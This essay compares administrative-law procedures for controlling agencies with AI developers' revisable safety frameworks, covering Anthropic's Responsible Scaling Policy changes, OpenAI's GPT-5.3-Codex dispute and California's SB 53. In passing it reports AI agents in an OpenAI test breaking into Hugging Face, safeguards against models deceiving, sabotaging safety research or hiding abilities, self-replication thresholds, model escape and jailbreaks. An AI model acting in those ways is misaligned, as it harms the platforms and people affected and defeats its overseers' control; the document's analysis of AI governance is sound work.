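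Suppose the coalition that settled on 5 inspections expects to lose the next election. If it keeps the agency dependent on Congress through yearly budgets and frequent hearings, its successors can use these to press for 2 inspections. The coalition could instead give the agency a board with long fixed terms, secure funding and a slow procedure for changing its rules. Its successors would then struggle to cut the number to 2. But if the board raised the number to 7, the original coalition would have just as much trouble bringing it back to 5, even if it won the election after all.

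Requirements for notice, evidence and court review make it harder for officials to change a policy, whether they are acting on their own initiative or on instructions from a new majority. The new majority can remove these requirements only by passing a new law.

How much legislators value such protection depends on their electoral prospects. A party with a rare majority has more to gain from making its policies hard to undo than a party that expects to govern most of the time, which would mostly be constraining itself. Volden (2002, cited in Gersen) found that US states used insulated boards more often when legislators faced greater political uncertainty.

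The procedures may help later voters by protecting a programme they rely on from a temporary majority, or hurt them by delaying a change they have just voted for. They also prolong mistakes, because legislators who learn that 5 inspections are too few will need longer to raise the number. The delay will do the most harm in fields where knowledge changes quickly.

### Who benefits from notice and comment

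McCubbins and colleagues expected procedures to keep an agency responsive to the groups the winning coalition favoured, an idea known as deck-stacking. Asimow (1994), in *On Pressing McNollgast to the Limits*, accepts that Congress sometimes designs special procedures for this purpose, but doubts that deck-stacking explains the standard notice-and-comment process of the Administrative Procedure Act.

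Asimow's main objection is that this process gives opponents of the original law the same chance to take part as its supporters. It tends to help whichever groups are best organised when the agency proposes its rule, and these may be the groups that lost in Congress. If they raise an alarm, the current legislature decides how to respond, and it may not want to defend a previous legislature's bargain. He also found no sign in the act's legislative history that Congress was thinking of oversight. He suggests that even the special procedures are sometimes a consolation for the losing side, which hopes they will be so burdensome that the agency does very little.

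Some of these objections have answers. In their later account of the 1946 act, McNollgast argue that New Deal Democrats wanted to make existing policies harder to change. That purpose doesn't require supporters to have better access than opponents, because a slow procedure protects existing policy regardless of who comments. Some alarms also go to the courts, which can annul a rule, rather than to the legislature. The silence of the legislative record is harder to answer, because McNollgast's evidence comes from votes on an earlier bill.

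The two sides differ most over cost. Asimow worries that people who accept the theory will want to add advisory committees, impact studies, oral hearings and detailed replies to every comment so that procedures fit oversight better. He urges them not to, because each addition delays good rules as well as bad ones. McNollgast agree that procedure is expensive, but in their theory the expense helps control agencies. On Stephenson's account, though, the same expense might also discourage an agency from finding out whether a change would be good.

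In *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy* (1998), Balla tested the deck-stacking claim on an overhaul of doctors' fees under Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people. The paper examines how the agency in charge, the Health Care Financing Administration, responded to comments in the notice-and-comment process. If the claim were right, the doctors whom the new system was meant to benefit would have had the most influence. Balla found that the agency was more responsive to doctors who expected their fees to fall.

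This is a single reform at a single agency, and Balla notes that Congress may have influenced the outcome by other means. Still, Asimow's argument would predict this result. People who expect to lose money have a strong reason to comment, and a procedure open to everyone lets them. The comment period usefully informed the agency about objections to the policy, but informing the agency is different from keeping the policy close to what its supporters wanted.

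Woods surveyed administrators in US state governments about required cost-benefit analyses, risk assessments and economic impact analyses. Administrators reported that elected politicians had less influence over the content of rules where agencies had to carry out these analyses. The association was clearest for rules that had to pass a cost-benefit test. These are administrators' perceptions, and a correlation can't establish that the requirements reduced politicians' influence. But the result contradicts the idea that more procedure simply means more political control. It fits better with Bawn's expectation that procedures that produce technical knowledge leave more room for drift. A finished cost-benefit study also gives an official an argument that a politician may find hard to answer.

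Agencies can sometimes avoid notice and comment altogether, because the Administrative Procedure Act exempts interpretations of existing law and general statements of policy. An agency may therefore announce a new reading of an old rule without consulting anyone, much as a developer might read an unchanged safety commitment more loosely. Courts can strike down an "interpretation" that creates a new legal duty, but Gersen describes the line between interpreting a duty and creating one as a lasting source of confusion. The political scientist Rachel Potter, interviewed in the Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy*, thinks research since the 1980s has overstated how tightly rulemaking procedures bind agencies.

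Gersen reports that, according to Hill and Brazier (1991) and Arnold (1987), procedural control requires the legislature to give clear guidance in favour of particular choices, design the procedures to last and have courts that reliably enforce them. Gersen adds that alarms may not work when an agency and the groups with access to it reach an agreement the legislature would dislike, because none of them has a reason to complain. He concludes that procedures affect policy, though not always in a direction legislators can predict. That seems right on this evidence, which better supports the claim that procedures expose and delay an agency's decisions than the claim that they steer them.

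### What oversight hearings achieve

Researchers long had trouble measuring oversight, because few committee hearings could mean that Congress had lost interest or that the agency was already doing what Congress wanted. Frequent hearings could even be a sign that control had failed. Several studies have found ways to address this problem.

Feinstein (2018), in *Congress in the Administrative State*, opens with a road-safety case. In 2000, after failed Firestone tyres had caused over a hundred deaths, Congress ordered the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration to set up, by mid-2002, a system for collecting manufacturers' data on accident claims. The agency's new leaders were friendlier to industry, and work went slowly. In 2002 members of a House subcommittee sharply criticised the head of the agency at a hearing. The agency completed the first phase nine months later and the last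 in mid-2004. The hearing appears to have sped up the work, but the members could also point to a deadline already set in law.

One case can't show that the hearing made the difference, so Feinstein collected 14,431 "infractions", problems at federal agencies that inspectors general, the Government Accountability Office (Congress's audit body) or newspaper editorials had raised. He recorded whether Congress held a hearing on each problem within a year and whether the problem recurred the year after. Problems that received a hearing were 18.5 percent less likely to recur than similar ones that didn't. In an average year, agencies committed 656 infractions, of which 239 continued or came back the next year. Feinstein estimates that hearings prevented another 47 from doing so.

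The comparison depends on how well the two groups match, and committees don't choose their subjects at random. A hearing works because of the threat that Congress might follow it with legislation, so Feinstein argues that committees hold hearings when that threat is believable. They also avoid hearings that might lead the full Congress to pass a law the committee opposes. The subcommittee that questioned the road safety agency also had authority over the Consumer Product Safety Commission, but it held no hearing on the commission that year, even though consumer groups were criticising the commission heavily. If committees pick the cases where an agency is most ready to give way, some of the improvement may come from that choice. A problem may also disappear from editorials because the newspapers have moved on to other subjects.

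In *Efficacy of Congressional Oversight*, Ban and Hill study agencies' improper payments to contractors and clients, an outcome less open to that doubt. Congress has tried to reduce these payments since the early 2000s. Ban and Hill matched payment data to hearings, letters, reports from the committees that control spending, new statutes and executive action. They found that improper payments fell after hearings, but the effect was small compared with the size of the problem.

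The two studies' findings differ partly because they measure different outcomes. Feinstein measures whether a complaint recurs, and an agency can often resolve a specific complaint by changing one practice or finishing one late project. Improper payments arise across large programmes, and an administrator embarrassed at a hearing can't stop them all. Together, the studies support using hearings to correct faults that somebody has already found and that the agency has the means to fix.

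Influence over policy in general is harder to observe than the correction of a fault, so Clinton, Lewis and Selin, in *Influencing the Bureaucracy* (2014), surveyed the officials who carry out policy. In 2007 and 2008, when Democrats controlled Congress and George W. Bush was president, they approached 6,690 federal executives and programme managers, and a third of them (2,225 people in 128 agencies and bureaus) gave at least a partial answer. Each rated how much influence Congress's committees and the White House had over policy in their agency, and estimated how many committees actively oversaw the agency. The researchers subtracted the committees' rating from the White House's to get a score from −4 (complete domination by Congress) to +4 (complete domination by the White House).

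Executives at agencies overseen by more committees reported relatively more influence for the president. Each step up in the number of committees, such as from one or two to three or four, was associated with a 0.22 increase in the White House's score, nearly a third of a standard deviation. The difference was smaller among executives within the same agency, between 0.07 and 0.09. Clinton and colleagues controlled for the number of policy areas an agency covered, its political leaning and its importance to Bush's agenda. They suggest that committees may disagree, leave the work to one another or find it hard to coordinate, while a president can act alone. At the time, 108 committees and subcommittees had authority over the Department of Homeland Security.

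An agency's statutory form had a larger association with influence than the number of committees did. Executives in independent commissions, whose members the president could not then dismiss at will, gave the White House a relative score 0.78 lower than other executives did. This is only weak evidence that a structure fixed in advance can shift control away from the president, because Congress may have chosen that structure for agencies where its influence was already strong. The survey also covers only one period of divided government and measures perceived influence.

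Feinstein recommends giving more than one committee authority over each agency, so that a single unrepresentative committee can't prevent a hearing. Clinton and colleagues' survey suggests that this would weaken Congress's influence relative to the president. Both could be right, since extra committees might uncover more failures but also make it harder for Congress to agree on what the agency should do instead.

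## How AI developers' safety commitments have changed

An AI developer can drop a promise in its safety framework by publishing a new version, while an agency can't drop a procedure in its founding statute unless Congress passes a new law. Most of the evidence on how developers use this freedom comes from Anthropic, because it logs its changes and has admitted some lapses. The length of Anthropic's record doesn't mean it has kept its promises less well than others, since a company that published less could have moved further from its original commitments with little public evidence of it.

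### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2025

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which required stricter safeguards for more capable models. ASL-3, for example, includes protections against people with modest skills using a model to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic's central promise, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, was to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its models advanced faster than its safeguards.

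A year later Anthropic checked whether it had followed the policy and found four shortfalls, which it still lists on the policy's web page (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished one round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. It had replaced some of the tasks specified for testing a model's autonomy, which on one reading required amending the policy first. Some tests left out basic ways of drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step. In one area, the tests couldn't establish the policy's safety margin, a sixfold increase in scale.

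These departures were minor, and Anthropic judged that they posed minimal risk. It responded to the weak testing techniques by starting to track such gaps, and to the other three shortfalls by changing the text. Version 2.0, in October 2024, extended the interval to six months, clarified the wording about tasks and replaced the sixfold margin with a more general requirement. Anthropic said it extended the interval because the three-month deadline had led its teams to prioritise how often they tested over how well. That is a good reason to change a rule, but a company that simply found the rule inconvenient might give the same reason. The disclosure counts in Anthropic's favour, since outsiders could hardly have noticed a three-day delay.

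Version 2.2 is harder to judge because of its timing. In May 2025 Anthropic amended a footnote so that its ASL-3 security standard no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. The earlier wording had made an exception only for highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued that the main danger came from large numbers of people using a model without its safeguards, and that this was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a trick for getting past the safeguards) than through theft. That argument may be right, but Anthropic relaxed the standard in the same month that it activated its ASL-3 safeguards, when the standard first applied.

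### The pause commitment before and after version 3.0

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless" it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 of the policy removed this language, as Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary published by the research organisation GovAI.

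Anthropic's old promise had an exception, which in 2023 covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. Version 2.0 widened the exception. Anthropic might now lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic's models would then add little to the risk. If it did so, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

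Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits Anthropic to a delay in only two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model. For now, that means a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. The table compares the two policies for such a model when adequate safeguards aren't ready.

| What Anthropic knows about its rivals | Before version 3.0 | Version 3.0 |
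|---|---|---|
| None will soon have a comparable model | Pause | Delay until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until its lead ends |
| All those with comparable models have strong safeguards | Pause | Delay until its own safeguards are as good as theirs |
| One has a comparable model and weak safeguards | May lower its requirements | No promise to delay |
| The evidence is unclear | Pause | Anthropic uses its own judgement |

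The last row may matter most, because companies seldom know much about one another's unreleased models. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that it will often be unable to tell which situation it is in. The old promise to pause applied even when Anthropic was unsure about its rivals, but the new policy requires a delay only if Anthropic has clear evidence about them. This shifts the burden of proof, much as the burden differs between drugs and industrial chemicals in American law.

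Anthropic replaced the pause with duties to explain itself. Every three to six months, it must publish a Risk Report that assesses the danger from its models and explains whether their benefits justify it. These reports also cover some models that only its staff use. If Anthropic decides to go ahead largely because rivals pose similar risks anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company, must approve the report. Anthropic also publishes goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, but says they are "not hard commitments". It still promises to maintain its ASL-3 protections whatever its competitors do. It had planned to require itself to have security strong enough to stop most states from stealing a model, but now recommends this to the whole industry instead.

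Version 3.0 also removed the threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. Two weeks earlier, on 10 February 2026, Anthropic had determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not meet this threshold, but added that it was becoming harder to be confident of this. Crossing the threshold would have obliged Anthropic to set out the main risks from models pursuing the wrong goals and explain how it had dealt with them. Version 3.0 removed that obligation too. The practical loss may be small, because Anthropic had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 and its Risk Reports cover some of the same ground, but the obligation would have applied to any later models that crossed the threshold.

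### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main argument was that if one developer paused while others continued with weaker protections, the least careful companies would set the pace of AI development and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

In announcing the new version, Anthropic (2026) also said its thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a longer laboratory trial, but more powerful models were available before the trial ended. It applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution, but such uncertain results were weak grounds for persuading other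 companies or governments to do the same.

Anthropic had hoped that governments would take over some of this work as the dangers became clearer, but it said the political climate had instead turned against regulation. It also doubted that any company could meet the highest security standards alone, citing a report by the research institute RAND. The report found that stopping the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels loosely enough to comply with them, but it rejected this option because it would have kept the wording of the promise while defeating its purpose.

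Another reason, according to Williams and Freund, is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold. Admitting it could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause.

### The critics' objections

Many critics think Anthropic broke a promise that other people had relied on. thezvi collects several of their accounts, including one from Oliver Habryka, who recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. When someone complained that the policy was unclear about when Anthropic would pause, one employee replied that the conditions were "very clear" and accused the person of not having read it. Anthropic had always reserved the right to amend the policy, but Williams and Freund think the company gave the impression of a binding commitment and failed to correct that impression.

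thezvi also objects to the new default. The old exception assumed that a rival had crossed a threshold or was about to, which is why Anthropic could call its own addition to the risk small. Under version 3.0 it can be the first to cross, provided that somebody else is close behind, and its addition may then be large.

Williams and Freund worry about how the change will affect governments and other companies. A pause would have been a believable signal of danger because it would have required a sacrifice from the company, and it might have pushed governments to act. A company that reports an unacceptable risk but justifies releasing the model anyway would attract less attention. Other companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's and may copy the weaker promise without the reports.

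They add that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress, with outside review required only under narrow conditions. Anthropic could have promised minimum staffing for its safety goals, or a board vote before releasing any model above a certain capability. Neither promise would depend much on what rivals do, so competition does little to explain why Anthropic left them out. They also argue that if Anthropic believes only regulation can solve the underlying problem, it should campaign harder for regulation.

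Few of these critics wanted Anthropic to honour the old text whatever the consequences. Habryka calls the old policy unworkable and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it. Williams and Freund came to view the change more favourably as they studied it, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause and partly because Anthropic had not lowered any existing safeguard. They think admitting a constraint is better than leaving a promise in the policy that the company won't follow. thezvi agrees that announcing the change beforehand was better than breaking the promise later, but concludes that readers should now treat Anthropic's commitments as statements of intent.

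Anthropic's argument about competition is a good reason to make a promise conditional on what rivals do, but a weaker reason to assume the worst about them whenever the evidence is unclear.

### Later revisions and the AI research threshold

Anthropic has revised the policy four more times since February 2026.

| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Safety levels and the promise to pause |
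| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Longer testing interval, fewer fixed rules for tests, wider exception for rivals' conduct, new threshold for AI research |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes, AI research threshold split in two |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Narrower security standard for insiders |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | No general promise to pause, new Risk Reports and Roadmap |
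| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clearer AI research threshold, statement that Anthropic remains free to pause |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Power for the Trust to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | New definition of the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | AI research threshold revised again, public notice of redactions, fewer staff with access to full reports |

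Some of these changes strengthened the policy. Since version 3.2, Anthropic's management has needed the Trust's consent to choose the company's outside reviewers. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company must now disclose when it has removed material from a public report, but it has to show the full report to only 200 employees instead of everyone with regular clearance. Anthropic had presented the wider readership as a safeguard because staff could object if the public version was misleading. It says some of the information is too sensitive to share so widely as the company grows.

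Anthropic has had the most trouble defining its threshold for automated AI research. Version 3.0 set it at the point where a model could compress two years of progress into one, which could mean either that AI capabilities improved twice as fast or that researchers became twice as productive. Version 3.1 specified the first meaning. In Version 3.4's example, the computing power developers use and the efficiency of their algorithms each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain overall. Doubling the pace would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

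Version 3.4 also defines "normal". In an invented example, the fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much to research was a ninefold gain a year. This year's gain would have fallen to threefold without AI's help, but with it the gain is ninefold again. AI has doubled the pace compared with what would otherwise have happened, since a ninefold gain equals two years of threefold gains, but progress is no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this would not count, because the threshold requires the pace to double on both comparisons. It wants to detect the beginning of runaway self-improvement, and progress at a steady pace might not accelerate.

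Anthropic wrote this view into the policy, so the change was a revision rather than a reinterpretation. The revision makes the threshold harder to reach, and it took effect a week before 15 July, the date of the models assessed in the next Risk Report. In that report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards the view that the models had not crossed the threshold. When the estimate is this close, a small change in the definition or the data can determine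 whether the models count as having crossed it.

Zinner reports that on 10 November 2026 Anthropic declared in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. This counts against the suspicion that it would keep redefining the threshold to avoid reaching it. But the declaration also had milder consequences than it would have had under the old policy. Reaching the threshold now commits Anthropic to ambitious security research, detailed logs of its internal AI work, tests of its models' behaviour and reports that outsiders review, but doesn't by itself require a pause. Anthropic's defenders say the old policy discouraged honest declarations, and if it did, Anthropic would be expected to be more willing to make one under the new policy.

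### What Anthropic did after dropping the promise

Later in November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and that no security incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

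thezvi had promised to admit being wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. Amodei considers six weeks very substantial when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Either way, Anthropic held back without a general promise to do so. But nobody could have predicted the delay from the text of the policy, and nobody can count on another.

Anthropic also announced an experimental waiting period. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model in research to make later models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this wholly inadequate for the danger Amodei describes. Amodei called it a small first step. A 14-day period leaves less room for interpretation than a standard such as "acceptable" risk, although Anthropic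 still decides which models advance the frontier.

The Roadmap's goals don't bind Anthropic, but it has met some of them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026 the company completed an automated system for finding jailbreaks, almost three months before its target date. Anthropic set the goal, which was to match or exceed what outside participants in its reward programmes could find together, and also judged the result.

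Anthropic's first Risk Report concluded that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR was judging the quality of the report's argument, not whether Anthropic had kept its commitments.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the second report, notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests and answers. The company had not noticed the gap earlier, and it revised its past assessment of the risk from chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic had promised to maintain such filters, so the gap may have been a breach, depending on what it let through. It seems to have been an accident, which neither a ban on amendments nor clearer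 wording would have prevented, but Anthropic did disclose it in one of the reports that version 3.0 had introduced.

### OpenAI's framework and the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has also let the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This provision is closer to Anthropic's old exception than to version 3.0, because OpenAI's normal requirements stay in force until a rival acts. It is narrower than the old exception in one respect. The rival must have released the system, while Anthropic's exception also applied if a rival was about to cross a threshold.

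OpenAI also tightened its safety rules between August and November 2026, after AI agents in one of its tests broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A law that slowed every revision equally would have delayed both these changes and Anthropic's weaker pause commitment.

The clearest dispute over reinterpretation began in February 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said the model was the first to reach the "High" category for cybersecurity in OpenAI's safety framework. For models in that category, the framework requires safeguards against a model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained that OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

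Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports both readings of the framework. According to the Midas Project, the model's "High" rating in cybersecurity was enough to require the safeguards. OpenAI replied that the safeguards are required only when this capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had clarified the intent in the safety report released with the model.

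Even OpenAI's reading requires someone to decide whether the model has long-range autonomy. OpenAI concluded that it didn't, based on substitute tests and the judgement of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. But it acknowledged having no definitive way to measure this ability. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led international comparisons of how well models complete tasks on their own.

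Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, didn't find the wording ambiguous. He argued that OpenAI could have admitted it hadn't followed its plan, or changed the plan before the release. Either OpenAI departed from its framework and defended the release afterwards with a looser reading, as Calvin's argument implies, or it followed a framework it had drafted badly. In California, breaching a published framework can now lead to a fine, but the attorney general would not say whether the state was investigating.

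### Why commitments change

Anthropic gives competition as its most prominent reason for version 3.0, and competition may have mattered at OpenAI too. Nolan describes GPT-5.3-Codex as part of OpenAI's effort to regain its lead in AI coding. But companies also compete for staff, which can strengthen commitments. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He claims those companies often then become more interested in the practice. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first, though the timing doesn't show whether recruitment, public pressure or their own concerns persuaded them.

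Developers have also learned that some early rules were poor. In 2023 Anthropic treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as a reason to apply stricter safeguards. A year later it decided that the level of ability it had chosen didn't justify those safeguards, and that reaching it should lead to further testing instead. Developers can also add rules as they learn, as Anthropic did in the same revision by introducing the threshold for AI research.

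Ambiguous thresholds give a company more room to follow its own judgement. In a later post, *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi expects any leading developer to change or ignore a threshold if its model technically crosses it but seems harmless. The same developer would probably take precautions with an obviously dangerous model that fell just short of the threshold. If so, a written threshold constrains a company least in doubtful cases, where outsiders have the most reason to want a fixed rule.

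The burden of keeping a promise helps explain whether it survived. Anthropic found that it could afford its ASL-3 safeguards, and version 3.0 keeps them without conditions. It gave up more demanding promises about safeguards it had not yet built, some of which it thought no company could achieve alone. A company can maintain existing protections with little change to its plans. The promises most likely to change are those that would require it to spend heavily or wait while its rivals go ahead. A government would also have most reason to write these promises into law.

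## What frontier AI laws fix in advance and what they leave to the developer

California's frontier AI law requires each large developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework. It doesn't require any developer to pause or to use a particular safeguard. Researchers call this approach management-based regulation, because the law makes a company follow its own plan for managing risk instead of prescribing a technology or a result. A promise in the framework becomes legally binding, but the developer decides whether to make it and can remove it later. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws.

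### California's SB 53, step by step

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026. It requires a framework only from large frontier developers, the companies above the state's revenue and computing thresholds. The computing total includes the original training run, fine-tuning and other later training. Smaller frontier developers must still publish a basic report on each new model and may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk.

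The legislature also defined catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control. A cyberattack in which a criminal directs the model's every step therefore seems to fall outside the definition, however much damage it causes.

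Within these limits, the developer makes most of the decisions.

| Step | What the statute fixes | What the developer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the framework | Ten topics, including risk thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, security of model weights and internal use | Its approach to each topic, including how high to set a threshold |
| Following it | A duty to implement the framework and comply with it | How much to promise and, at first, what the promise means |
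| Releasing a model | A report by the release date that summarises the risk assessments, their results, any outside involvement and other steps taken under the framework | Which tests to run and whether the results justify release |
| Describing its conduct | A ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith | What else to disclose, and what to redact for reasons such as trade secrets or security |
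| Reviewing the framework | A review at least once a year | Whether to update anything |
| Changing it | Publication of the new text and a justification within 30 days of a material change | What to change, when and why |

One of the ten topics is how the developer uses outsiders to assess catastrophic risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote partly to meet this law, states that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input from external experts". That covers the topic, but OpenAI could release a model that no outsider had tested and still comply with its framework. Legislators knew they were leaving developers this discretion. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a September hearing, notes that the bill sets no particular standards and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage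 catastrophic risks.

SB 53 also lets the developer choose procedural rules that McCubbins and colleagues expected legislators to fix, such as who has the burden of proof. A framework would satisfy the statute whether it required the company's scientists to show that a model is safe before release or allowed release unless somebody showed that the model is dangerous.

### One pledge, ignored, stretched and deleted

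Suppose a developer's framework contains this promise: "We will not release a model that can carry out cyberattacks by itself unless a filter blocks requests for them." Tests show that its new model has this ability, but the filter isn't ready.

If the developer releases the model anyway, it violates SB 53, which sets a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a large frontier developer that fails to comply with its own framework. The penalty depends on how severe the violation is. Acting in good faith might reduce it but isn't a defence, because the good-faith exception applies only to statements. The developer must also publish its report on the model by the release date. An accurate report would give the attorney general evidence of the violation, and one that implies the filter was working would probably be a second violation.

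Suppose the developer switches on a filter in its own chatbot, but not for business customers who connect their software to the model directly. It decides that this keeps the promise. SB 53 gives no official the power to settle what a framework means before a release, so whether the developer has violated the law depends on whether a court accepts its reading. The attorney general would have to sue and argue that the promise covered business customers too. If the court agreed, the developer would have broken its duty to comply, even if it sincerely believed its own reading. Its public claim to have followed the framework might still be lawful if the claim was reasonable. If the framework had promised only "appropriate" filtering, the attorney general would have a much weaker case.

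In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, OpenAI and the Midas Project read the same safeguard requirement differently. According to *GPT-5.3-Codex*, OpenAI's safety report on the model, the company had no definitive evidence that the model reached the "High" threshold in cybersecurity, but treated it as "High" because it couldn't rule this out. Nolan reports that the Midas Project also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear wording before the release. SB 53 would have allowed OpenAI to clarify the requirement or remove it.

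In the third version of the invented case, the developer deletes its promise on 1 June and releases the model without a filter on 2 June. It does not violate SB 53 as long as it publishes the new framework and a justification by 1 July. The justification could be that a competitor has released a similar model without a filter. The law sets no standard for the justification, and nobody has the power to reject an inadequate one.

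The attorney general might still argue that a developer must follow the published version of its promise until it publishes another. A court might agree, because the statute has no rule on when a change takes effect, and the developer's website could show the old promise for up to 30 days after the change. But a cautious developer could avoid this problem by posting the new text on the morning of the release.

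A developer in California must give the public its reasons for changing its safety plan only after it has made the change, whereas the EPA must give its reasons before it changes a rule under the Clean Air Act. The developer's reasons can still embarrass it and give journalists and legislators something to respond to. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, told Nolan that the law sets a low floor. A company can adopt whatever safety plan it likes and change it as needed, so long as it doesn't violate the plan or lie about it.

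### Promises outside the statutory framework

A developer can also exempt a promise from the duty to comply by putting it in a document other than the one the law requires. Anthropic and OpenAI each publish one document to satisfy the law and another that describes their own policy.

Anthropic's statutory document is its Frontier Compliance Framework, introduced in *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025). Its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. Two months after introducing the framework, Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause from the voluntary policy, which by the company's own account SB 53 did not govern. It published its reasons anyway. When it introduced the framework, Anthropic had praised SB 53 for ensuring that developers couldn't abandon such commitments "quietly", which fairly describes what the revision rule can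 achieve for the documents it covers.

A developer's statutory document can cover risks that its voluntary policy doesn't mention. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic's statutory document covers cyberattacks and radiological and nuclear threats, whereas the company removed its voluntary policy's references to all three in version 3.0.

In May 2026, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, which it names as the framework SB 53 requires. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, three months earlier, was about wording in the company's older Preparedness Framework. When OpenAI (2026) announced the new framework, it described the older one as still the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law. Anyone making the same complaint today would first have to show that the new framework contains the safeguard at issue, or that the older one is also legally binding.

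The two documents also seem to differ on when OpenAI must stop developing a model. The Preparedness Framework requires certain safeguards before development can continue on a model with critical cybersecurity abilities, as Nathan Calvin of Encode points out in Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026). He thought the experimental models behind the July attack on Hugging Face appeared to have reached that level. The Frontier Governance Framework clearly prohibits deploying a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. It allows further development when the risk is acceptable, but has no equally clear rule for stopping development when it isn't.

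A court may eventually have to decide which documents count as a developer's frontier AI framework under SB 53. The law defines a framework by its function, as documented protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework fits that description, and the newer document refers readers to it for details of how OpenAI governs deployment. But the law refers to a developer's framework in the singular, and OpenAI has said which document is its framework. If courts enforced every safety document a company published, companies would also have a reason to stop publishing voluntary ones.

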